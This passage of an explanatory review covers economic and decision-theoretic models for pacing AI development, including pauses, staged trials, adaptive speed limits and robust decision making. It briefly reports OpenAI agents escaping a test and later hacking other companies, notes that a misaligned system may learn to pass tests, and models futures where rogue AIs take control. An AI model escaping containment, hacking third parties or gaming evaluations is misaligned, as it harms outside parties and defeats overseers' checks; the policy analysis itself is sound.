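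Evidence that safety research works well would therefore save customers a lot. The cheaper version has no margin for error, so at the fitted productivity it leaves more risk than the 13 percent version, which allows for productivity as low as 0.69.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless of the rule. That is hard to believe if companies have no paying customers for two and a half years. If they couldn't afford to keep buying chips at that rate, they would either need a larger share of their computing power to follow the original path or miss the deadline. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares avoid this problem by reserving most computing power for customers.

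In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks whether the computing power for extra safety work should come from customers or capability research. The answer depends on what share of computing power customers will get once the takeoff is over. Above a certain share, it should come from customers alone, and below that share, some should come from capability research too.

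Learning first also depends on early safety knowledge staying useful. If half of it no longer applies to the final model, the 12-month version that devotes all spare computing power to safety needs a productivity of 1.07 instead of 0.69. A later pause might then produce more useful knowledge, but it has to begin before the hazard passes the cap.

Gan gives an example with a looser cap of 0.15 a month, in which half of early knowledge is lost and safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. The company can keep both promises with a 12-month pause only if the pause starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the company doesn't gain enough knowledge that stays useful, and if it starts later, the company has already broken the cap. A regulator would have to recognise a window of little more than two months while AI was advancing very quickly.

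### Objections and the proposers' replies

The biggest weakness is that nobody has measured safety productivity. A regulator who wants to guarantee both limits needs evidence that rules out the bad cases, which is much harder to obtain than a best guess. Gan cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that current models help safety research achieve much more than it did a few years ago. Gan finds this encouraging, but it doesn't give a regulator a figure to rely on.

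The AI Futures Project suggests setting the risk cap at whatever level the United States could achieve alone, then adjusting it as evidence comes in. If China sped up, the government could relax the cap. That is a reasonable way to act under uncertainty, but it gives up the guaranteed limit on risk to keep the one on delay.

A monthly cap also does little to limit the total risk. Thirty months at a hazard of 0.0492 add up to a cumulative hazard of 1.476, or a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75 percent at full speed. Gan replies that the cap is only a maximum and that the hazard under learn-then-replay is usually far below it. But in his simulation, a company that slows down only when it reaches the cap still ends up with a 64.5 percent risk. A limit on the cumulative hazard would be a more meaningful promise. To keep the total risk below 10 percent, for example, the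 regulator could cap the cumulative hazard at about 0.105 for the whole takeoff. Gan points out that such a limit would have the same problem with the deadline.

The AI Futures Project expects companies to try to persuade risk assessors that their AI is safe, and it warns that a badly run assessment system could displace rules that are harder to cheat. A government could also use biased assessments to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the judgement was unfair. The group proposes using several assessors, giving each the same weight for every company, and starting with limits on computing power while better institutions develop. It thinks those limits are harder to abuse because they apply equally to all frontier companies and violations are easier to see. The proposal is consistent with *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), in which 166 experts generally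 agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

Honest assessors would still have trouble producing the numbers. The AI Futures Project notes that an outside report on several companies by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, contains no quantitative risk estimates. Even defining the event to forecast is hard, because an AI takeover might happen gradually, and by the time it was obvious the government might have lost the power to intervene. The group prefers earlier signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre, but admits these are vague.

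A minimum share for safety research requires telling it apart from capability research. Requiring companies to publish the research makes it less attractive to pass off capability work as safety work, but it could also make the research less useful, because companies won't want to test safety methods on secret production code if they have to publish the details. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a share of about 5 percent, which would be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities. Auditors could approve exceptions for sensitive code, and the government would raise the share to about 25 percent once the system seemed to work. The group also considers letting companies keep the research private and having auditors estimate how much it would improve their models.

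In Gan's simulations, the minimum shares still cut the risk by 59 points even if a fifth of the computing power for safety research also advances capabilities. With that overlap, a risk cap set to use the same 12 months of delay raises the risk by 24 points, whereas without it the cap lowers the risk by 10.5 points.

Enforcement also needs a legal basis. The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already require companies to slow down with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post replied that no existing law mentions limits on training or computing power, and estimated that new rules would take four to six years. Another pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Other readers noted that the outside assessors who now have deep access to AI companies are there by invitation, so a company could cooperate until an audit threatened its next training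 run and then withdraw access. Bank examiners don't face this problem because they have a legal right of entry.

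## Learning about a technology before committing to it

A regulator could set limits on risk and delay far more confidently if it knew how dangerous the technology was. Waiting may provide that knowledge, but some harms appear only once people use the technology, and by then it may be too late to withdraw it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they understand the harms, control has become slow and expensive.

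Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma without engaging with Collingridge's remedies. He wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and correct, and to keep alternatives available. For example, it is easier to change course with many small production units than with a few very large ones that rely on specialised infrastructure.

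The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of risk management and concludes that the dilemma is less of an obstacle than its strongest versions imply. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A car engine may be new, but chemists already understand its exhaust. Nuclear power and aviation can fail in ways that are hard to predict, but engineers gave them several layers of protection, and technically competent organisations run them.

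According to the same article, control is hardest when the mechanism of harm is new, when the harm depends on how people respond, or when the technology has broad and loosely defined capabilities. Advanced AI fits all three. Even in the successful cases, regulation usually came late. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started to reduce their emissions. Late regulation works only if the damage isn't sudden or irreversible.

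### What an irreversible step costs

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible step has an added disadvantage when better information is on its way, because whoever takes the step gives up the chance to act on that information. Option value is the value of keeping the choice open until the information arrives.

Suppose a technology has a 70 percent chance of turning out good, with a payoff of 100, and a 30 percent chance of turning out bad, with a payoff of −150. Adoption is permanent, and waiting one period shrinks all payoffs by a tenth.

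- Adopting now is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.
- If waiting reveals the truth, society adopts the technology only if it is good. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 90 = 63.
- If waiting reveals nothing, society faces the same gamble with smaller payoffs. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 25 = 22.5.

The case for delay therefore depends on whether people learn anything by waiting. With stakes this large, they don't have to learn much. If society has a probability p of detecting a bad technology while it waits, waiting is worth 22.5 + 40.5p, which is more than 25 when p is above about 6 percent.

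If society could instead drop the technology after one period, having received only a tenth of the payoffs, a bad technology would cause a loss of 15 instead of 150, and adopting now would be worth 70 − 4.5 = 65.5. Making adoption permanent lowers its value from 65.5 to 25, and the difference of 40.5 is the extra loss that Arrow, Fisher and Henry identified. If no information were coming, society would have no reason to drop the technology later, and the extra loss would be zero.

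### Gradual adoption

A society can also adopt a technology in some sectors and hold it back in others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which is a "disaster" in the model. Some sectors that are already using it when a disaster happens can't switch back to the old one. Schools, for instance, might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

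In the numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and each sector using the technology has a 50 percent chance of being unable to stop using it. In a sector that cannot stop, the harm is one to five times the sector's output. People learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come.

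A sector should adopt the new technology when:

Extra output per year > yearly chance of a disaster × chance of getting stuck × total loss from getting stuck

The old technology grows by 2 percent a year, people discount the future at 4 percent, and the two technologies start out equally productive. Acemoglu and Lensman's equations then give these results:

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one will ever come | Best share of sectors if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Best share if it grows 3.8% a year |
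|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Surprisingly, after the first couple of decades, a more capable technology should spread more slowly than a less capable one. One reason is that it does more harm when people misuse it. The other is that when output grows almost as fast as people discount future output, getting the benefits a few years later reduces their value only slightly.

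The size of this effect depends on the extreme assumption that a stuck sector stays stuck forever and the harm keeps growing with the technology. The present value of this permanent harm is about 71 times its current yearly amount at 2.6 percent growth, or 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), and 500 times at 3.8 percent growth. If people found a remedy within a few decades, the difference between the two cases would be much smaller.

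The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so this version doesn't apply to the 10 percent growth in Jones's work. In sectors where the harm is smaller than the technology's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

Private firms adopt too early because they count only the harm that falls on them. In one illustration, a firm in a sector where the harm is four times output acts as if the harm were twice output. By year 30, 92 percent of sectors would be using the slower-growing technology, while the best share is 29 percent.

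Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms, which would then be among the first to adopt the technology. A uniform tax slows everyone down but can't change the order. A separate tax for each sector could change it if the regulator knew how much harm the technology would do in each sector. A simpler rule lets the less dangerous sectors use the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some version of this rule is always better than leaving firms alone.

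### When only use reveals the harm

All of this assumes that people learn equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on human behaviour. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

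In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of society that uses the technology. The next table applies this to the example with payoffs of 100 and −150, and compares it with a case in which one period of waiting reveals whether the technology is harmful. If nobody could learn, society should adopt the technology everywhere when the chance that it is harmful is 30 percent, and nowhere when the chance is 45 percent. The figures in brackets show the value of the best choice.

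| What reveals the harm | Can society go back? | Where to adopt now if the chance of harm is 30% | Where to adopt now if it is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Yes | Everywhere (65.5) | Nowhere (49.5) |
| Waiting | No | Nowhere (63) | Nowhere (49.5) |
| Use | Yes | Everywhere (65.5) | Everywhere (48.3) |
| Use | No | In 53% of society (33.9) | In 49% of society (3.3) |

The pattern matches Gans's general results. If society can discover the harm only by using the technology and can reverse adoption, even a pessimist should adopt quickly to learn whether it is harmful. If society can't reverse adoption, an optimist should slow down and a pessimist should speed up, and in this example their choices end up almost the same.

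*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause on AI development. The trial in the last row of the table is hardly an experiment, because half of society adopts the technology permanently. At a 45 percent chance of harm, it is barely worth doing. The trial has to be this large only because the model assumes that discovery is proportional to use. If a permanent trial in a tenth of society were enough to reveal whether the technology is harmful, it would be worth 59.2 at a 30 percent chance of harm, almost as much as learning by waiting.

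Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people could notice and respond to. The argument for learning through use is much weaker for extinction, because the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself.

Testing before release, as in Bostrom's testing model, avoids some of this danger. But a test can also do harm, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from one in 2026.

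### Limited trials and regulatory sandboxes

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study trials in which a developer releases an AI system to a limited group of users. In their model, unlike in Gans's, a small group can reveal a lot. But the developer is more optimistic than the public about the system's dangers, and the regulator can't observe how much more.

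This disagreement undermines the economist's usual remedy of taxing the harm, where a regulator charges developers for damage after it happens. This works if everyone agrees about the risks, but a developer who thinks harm is unlikely expects to pay little and releases the system too widely. Liability works even less well if the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

The regulator could instead tax developers in advance for the expected damage. The right tax would be higher for more optimistic developers, so they would pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate would leave some trials too large and others too small.

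Guerreiro and his co-authors propose a two-stage solution. When the danger is uncertain enough, the regulator caps the number of users in the trial. After seeing the results, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator has to form its own view of the risks but doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

Some companies already run limited releases voluntarily. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which restricted access to Claude Mythos so that the company could learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as support for their model, since people had told them that no firm would hold back a product to learn about its risks. But their model also predicts that developers left to themselves will run trials that are too large and later release some systems that they should withdraw.

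The paper's treatment of irreversible releases is less convincing. It represents irreversibility by giving the second stage no weight, which makes a trial pointless, so the regulator allows systems with positive expected value and forbids the rest. But in practice, as in Gans's model, a developer who can't take a system back from its first users can still learn from them whether to give it to everyone else.

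In a regulatory sandbox, firms can test new products under supervision and within limits. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. The United States and Germany run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman also use the term "regulatory sandbox" for their rule that bars a technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date, although that rule involves no supervised testing.

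Limiting the number of users is a suitable way to reduce harms that grow with that number, such as fraud or bad financial advice. It offers much less protection if a single copy of a system could do enormous damage.

### A quota for firms that know more

A firm that knows more than the regulator may want to continue when the public, if it knew what the firm knows, would want it to stop. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case result across everything the firm might learn.

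One proposal is to charge a firm a fixed fee for starting risky research, with no further tax as the research continues, and to set a hard quota on how far the research may go. Without further tax, the firm is free to respond to what it discovers. If bad news makes the firm want to stop, the public would want it to stop too, because the firm is more eager to continue than the public is. A badly designed tax on each additional step could make the firm stop even when continuing would be better for the public.

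The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. As long as no disaster happens, the firm may grow just confident enough to take each further step, even though the public would want more evidence. This can happen with risks like pandemics and market crashes, which may come without smaller accidents to warn people beforehand. Without a quota, the public's losses can be unlimited in some versions of the model. An ordinary tax on each step doesn't solve the problem, because the firm may become optimistic enough to pay it.

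For example, suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being good. At development level L, the firm gains L if the technology is good and loses L if it is bad. The public has the same gains and losses, except that it loses a further 0.1 × L² if the technology is bad. Before learning anything, the firm expects a net gain of 0.6L, and the public expects a net gain of 0.6L − 0.02L².

The public's expected payoff from the technology is highest at a level of 15. But Koh and Sanguanmoo also count the fee as a benefit to the public, so they choose the level that maximises the sum of the public's and the firm's payoffs. This gives a quota of 30, for which the firm would pay at most 0.6 × 30 = 18. The public then expects to break even on the technology itself and keeps the fee of 18. At a level of 15, it would expect 4.5 from the technology and a fee of at most 9. If the public cares little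 about the revenue, the best quota moves back towards 15.

A drawback of the quota is that it also stops a firm that has discovered the technology is very good, because the regulator can't tell this firm from a weakly optimistic one. If the regulator also learns as development continues, it can raise the quota after good news and lower it after bad news.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

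The main model in the 2024 paper allows learning only through further development. In 2026 Koh and Sanguanmoo modeled learning both by doing and by waiting. The two can interact, because a side effect may appear only when a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it controlled development directly and had only its own information. It makes that pace the maximum for the firm, which may go more slowly and pays no tax. For example, the regulator might allow the technology to reach 10 percent of its full scale in the first year, then raise the limit to 30 percent in the second year if the evidence is reassuring and keep it at 10 percent otherwise.

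This rule guarantees that the public will do at least as well, on average, as if the regulator had made every decision itself. No other rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can improve on the regulator's own best sequence of decisions.

The limit achieves this because the firm can either go as fast as the rule allows, which is the path the regulator would have chosen, or go more slowly. If it goes more slowly, it gives up some immediate gains, either because it has seen bad news or because it wants to stay small in case bad news arrives. Any slowdown that is worthwhile for the firm is also worthwhile for the public, because the firm cares more than the public about the gains, or less about the harms.

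Many rules that look good in advance are hard to stick to. A firm might rush or stall to push the regulator into changing the rule, or the regulator might lose its reason to enforce the rule once the technology has spread. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that offers the full guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it.

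The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The technology is either good or bad, and scaling it up makes things steadily better or steadily worse.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to take risks.
- The level of the technology never falls.
- The regulator can observe the level and enforce the limit.
- There is only one firm, so nobody overtakes it while it waits.

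If a firm slowed down for some other reason, such as keeping prices high, the public could lose from the delay. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's judgement, because a regulator that badly underestimates the danger would choose a reckless path, and the speed limit would allow the firm to follow it.

The basic model leaves out safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo add it by letting a bad technology become good over time, which is less likely the further the technology has scaled up. Waiting then gives people time to fix the technology as well as learn about it, and an adjusted speed limit provides the same guarantee.

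Koh and Sanguanmoo support speed limits, but they think the best-known call for an AI pause, an open letter from 2023, came too early. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that, in hindsight, stronger systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies.

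A good outcome wouldn't prove that going ahead was the right choice. In the example with a 30 percent chance of harm, adopting the technology at once turns out well seven times in ten, even when waiting would reveal whether it is harmful and would be worth more than twice as much on average.

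## Choosing when probabilities cannot be trusted

Most of the models so far need a probability of catastrophe, but estimates for advanced AI range from about 5 percent to 75 percent. Decision theorists speak of "deep uncertainty" when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the model, the probabilities or the values. Several rules can still rank the options, but their rankings may differ.

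### Three rules and three answers

Suppose a new technology is either safe or dangerous, and a society has three options. The payoffs are made up, and higher is better.

| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Expected value at a 20% chance of danger | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 0 | **80** | 0 | 40 |
| Short pause | 85 | 30 | 74 | 30 | **15** |
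| Long ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | **40** | 60 |

Maximising expected value means weighting each payoff by its probability. Full speed has the highest expected value, at 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Someone who judges each option by its worst case would instead choose the ban, whose payoff is never below 40.

Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, favors the pause. Regret is how far an option falls short of the best available choice in the same state of the world. If the technology is safe, full speed is best, so the pause has a regret of 15 and the ban 60. If it is dangerous, the ban is best, so the pause has a regret of 10 and full speed 40. The largest regret is therefore 15 for the pause, 40 for full speed and 60 for the ban.

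If the chance of danger is p, full speed has an expected value of 100 − 100p and the pause 85 − 55p. These are equal when 45p = 15, so the pause is better than full speed once the chance of danger exceeds one third. It stays better than the ban until about 82 percent. Choosing between full speed and the pause therefore only requires knowing whether the chance of danger is more or less than one third, but the estimates given earlier fall on both sides of that threshold.

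A range of probabilities can still rule out an option. If everyone agrees that p is between 10 and 50 percent, full speed is worth between 50 and 90, the pause between 57.5 and 79.5, and the ban 40. They can all reject the ban even if they disagree about the other two.

The two rules that do without probabilities also have defects. The worst-case rule takes no account of how much a society gives up for a slightly better worst case. If the ban scored only 31 in both states, the rule would still rank it above the pause, even though that means giving up 54 points if the technology is safe to gain 1 if it is dangerous. Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can change which option is best. Suppose a crash defence programme would score 10 if the technology is safe and 100 if it is dangerous. The largest regrets become 100 for full speed, 70 for the pause, 60 for the ban and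 90 for the programme, so the ban now ranks first.

Decision-makers should say which rule they are using, because the choice matters this much. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone deciding whether to deploy a frontier AI system should record which decision frame they chose and why. An auditor could then tell whether two people disagree about the danger or only about the rule.

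### The precautionary principle

Governments appeal to the precautionary principle more often than to any of these rules. Its weak form appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This form does not specify which measures governments should take.

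The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In the most extreme version described in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), a government prohibits anything that might endanger public health or safety until its proponents prove it safe. Every revolutionary technology creates some risk, so this would rule out transformative AI for the foreseeable future.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market protects some patients from its side effects but leaves others exposed to the disease. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. For AI, the principle would forbid development at full speed, because that might cause a catastrophe, and also forbid a ban, because AI-designed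 medicines might have saved patients' lives.

The objection doesn't apply to a principle that weighs both sides. Winter and Bullock note that the EU's version requires a cost-benefit analysis that includes the costs of failing to regulate. But that analysis again requires probabilities.

Other replies restrict the principle to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself supports special precautions against those. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends using the worst-case rule when nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could turn out unacceptably badly. In the table, this supports the ban only if a payoff of 40 is good enough. A dying patient would probably disagree, as would anyone who shares Bostrom's view that permanently giving up a technology could itself be an existential catastrophe. Gardiner's version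 avoids Sunstein's objection, but it helps only people who already agree that life without the technology is acceptable.

A more ambitious argument treats extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept the logic but doubt that it settles much about AI, partly because AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have happened. This is a good objection, because if both choices risk an infinite loss, the probabilities matter again. It is weaker against a short pause, which would only delay AI's protection against those other risks.

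Winter and Bullock instead prefer the rough guide that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. That record is useful evidence about most technologies, but it could not include one that had ended humanity, because nobody would have survived to observe it.

### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then at the RAND Corporation, set out another approach in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Instead of agreeing on a forecast and then finding the best policy for it, analysts start with a policy and look for the futures in which it fails. The method, known as robust decision making, has five steps:

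1. Analysts and decision-makers list their goals, the available policies, the uncertain factors and the models that connect them.
2. A computer simulates each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain factors. Nobody has to say how likely any of them is.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions under which a policy misses its goals.
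4. They revise the policy to deal with those conditions and test it again.
5. They show the decision-makers the remaining trade-offs, including how likely the bad conditions would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

The one-third threshold in the example is a simple case of step 5. People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree that it is well above or below a threshold.

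A RAND team led by David Groves used the method on the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people, and published the results in 2013. The team created 23,508 futures by combining 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how managers would run the reservoirs. One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, above 1,000 feet. Under existing policy, the lake tended to fall below that level when the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. The river's average over the past century is close to 15 million, so the system could fail without a drastic change in climate.

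The team then tested packages of measures such as water conservation, reuse and desalination, adding each measure only when conditions in a simulated future made it necessary. These packages made failures less common but did not eliminate them. Some conservation was worthwhile in almost every future, so managers could start on it before settling their disagreement about the climate.

Gan's tests of pacing rules resemble steps 2 to 4 on a small scale. Limiting capability research raises the risk in futures where safety research achieves almost nothing. A revised policy could leave capability research alone and move computing power from customers to safety research. This wouldn't raise the risk even in those futures, but it lowers the risk less than the limit does when safety research works well.

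Work on AI governance has begun to borrow from this field. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites robust decision making and a 2025 study that applied it to British state support for nuclear programmes. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty. It proposes that policymakers should be able to act early and scale up their response, that rules should adapt quickly to changing conditions, and that risk thresholds should allow for the behaviour of complex systems. These aims could guide the design of a pacing rule, but they don't determine whether pausing is better than continuing.

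The main obstacle to a full application is the lack of an agreed model. The Colorado team could rely on a century of flow measurements and well-understood reservoirs, but for advanced AI, the relationship between research, capability and danger is in dispute. Simulating thousands of futures with one model of that relationship would explore the model's inputs thoroughly but leave out every future in which the model is wrong.

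### Adaptive policy pathways

A policy may also be robust because people can change it in time. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described a way to plan such changes, which they called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out each policy's tipping point, the conditions under which it would stop meeting its goals. They then map the policies that could follow it. Finally, they choose signposts to monitor and set a trigger value for each that leaves enough time to prepare the next policy before the current one fails.

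Britain's Environment Agency uses this approach to protect London from tidal flooding. It monitors signposts such as sea level and plans to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the Thames Barrier, so that the new defences can be in place by 2070. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can decide earlier.

A conditional pause on AI would be a short pathway of this kind, and so is the adaptive speed limit, under which a regulator moves the cap as evidence comes in. The hardest part is setting the trigger early enough to leave time to respond. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cybersecurity capabilities are doubling every five months. At that rate, if a government needed two years to prepare a rule, systems would be about 28 times as capable by the time it was ready (2 to the power of 24/5). The trigger would have to be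 set at less than a twenty-eighth of the dangerous level, when many people would still see no reason to act.

A signpost can also become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost over $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind a leading reasoning system. They would let a regulatory agency set the threshold, because an agency can update it much faster than a legislature can pass a new law.

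Planners can measure sea level directly, but for AI they have to rely on tests, which a misaligned system may learn to pass. A pathway with a poor signpost can be worse than a fixed date, because everyone may feel safe until a trigger that comes too late.

### Preparing without choosing a speed

Some writers hope to find policies that people can support whatever they believe about AI. Winter and Bullock call their version "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build up their ability to regulate well if it became necessary. The case rests on four assumptions:

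- Transformative AI could plausibly arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to manage it.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

Winter and Bullock's proposals include reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft and hiring more experts. The burden on companies would be small. An abandoned US reporting rule, for example, would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. The strategy is radical because they would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They argue that even a 5 percent chance that a measure proves useful would easily justify it.

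Fist, Khan and their co-authors, writing for the Institute for Progress, reach a similar position from doubt about pacing itself. They aren't certain that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so they look for preparations that meet five criteria. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
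- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research never becomes dangerous;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

They find 23 such policies. One would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. Another would fund technology for verifying how rivals use their AI chips, a field they estimate has barely 50 people working in it. A third would have the Center write guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk, so that companies and the government have a plan before anyone crosses one.

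These preparations are valuable under a very wide range of views, but the government must still choose a speed, because AI development continues while it prepares. In the example, radical optionality means going at full speed with a chance of stopping later. Suppose a prepared government has a chance q of recognising the danger and stopping in time, and that stopping then yields 40, the same as the ban. The strategy yields 100 if the technology is safe and 40 × q on average if it is dangerous.

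If preparation has almost no downside, this is better than unprepared full speed for any q above zero. It is better than the short pause in both states only if q is above 75 percent. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of danger should prefer it to the pause if q is above 37.5 percent, and someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent should prefer it whatever q is. Whether these two people disagree about pausing therefore depends on how well they expect governments to respond.

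Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may eventually not be enough, because imminent danger could require real regulation. They leave expanded emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them against political opponents or companies it dislikes. This fear is reasonable, but they concede that the classic catastrophes call for quick and decisive executive action. Leaving out those powers lowers q in the situations where the strategy depends on it.

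They also address the more general worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. They argue that most of their proposals provide information and expertise, and that elected officials oversee the agencies. They also expect an unprepared government to regulate more clumsily than a prepared one, which is plausible given the Commerce Department order that led Anthropic to disable its best models for everyone.

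The term "low-regret" also needs care. Minimax regret compares options by their largest regret, which may occur whether AI turns out to be safe or dangerous. Most of the five criteria limit regret if AI is safe, by keeping costs and interference low, but even full speed has no regret in that case. If AI is dangerous, regret depends on whether anyone acts when a threshold is crossed.

Preparing leaves room for a pause. Winter and Bullock oppose a moratorium, but they urge people who want one to support the same preparations in the meantime. A government could also pause briefly and prepare during the pause. Postponing the decision makes sense if better information will arrive before an irreversible step, but supporters and opponents of an early pause disagree about whether it will.

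### When the long run may be unknowable

All of these methods assume that people can say whether an outcome is good or bad once they have described it. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, doubts that people can do this under impartial altruism, which gives weight to everyone affected, however distant in time or space. DiGiovanni's reason is "unawareness", meaning that people can picture many possible futures only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all.

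The argument, as DiGiovanni (2026) sets it out in *Cluelessness*, has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to weigh up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is too vague, they have no such reason and shouldn't force themselves to make a best guess.
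3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that vague.

It follows that impartial altruism never justifies preferring one action to another. That includes pausing AI and continuing with it.

DiGiovanni's earlier essay *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025) gives the formal rule that one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every plausible way of assigning the probabilities and values. In the table, if the chance of danger could be anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, neither full speed nor the pause would be better than the other. Adding one point to both of the pause's payoffs would still leave the two options unranked, whereas any small improvement would break an ordinary tie.

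DiGiovanni applies the rule to AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have harmful goals. In the model, the future may be controlled by rogue AIs, benevolent humans or malevolent humans, or there may be some other outcome. Futures controlled by rogue AIs are worth between 0 and 1. Each row below compares two sets of assumptions that differ mainly in one respect.

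| What differs | First assumption | Effect of the research | Second assumption | Effect of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future run by benevolent humans | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the chance of rogue AIs taking over | Down 0.5 points | +0.0005 | Up 0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| Rise in the chance of benevolent humans being in charge | 0.2 points | +0.0010 | 0.04 points | −0.0003 |

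In the first row, the research makes a rogue future 2 percentage points less likely, a benevolent one 1 point more likely and a malevolent one 0.1 points more likely. The remaining 0.9 points go to other futures, which are worth nothing here. If a rogue future is worth 0.7, a benevolent one 2.0 and a malevolent one −0.2, the total effect is −0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2.0 − 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0058. It becomes negative if a benevolent human future is worth less than 1.42, about twice as much as a rogue one.

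DiGiovanni acknowledges that the numbers are made up, and argues that nobody has grounds for choosing a narrower range. The example shows how the sign can flip, but it doesn't show that the ranges should be this wide. Someone confident that a future run by rogue AIs would be nearly worthless could rule out the negative result in the first row. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which is also the hardest to test.

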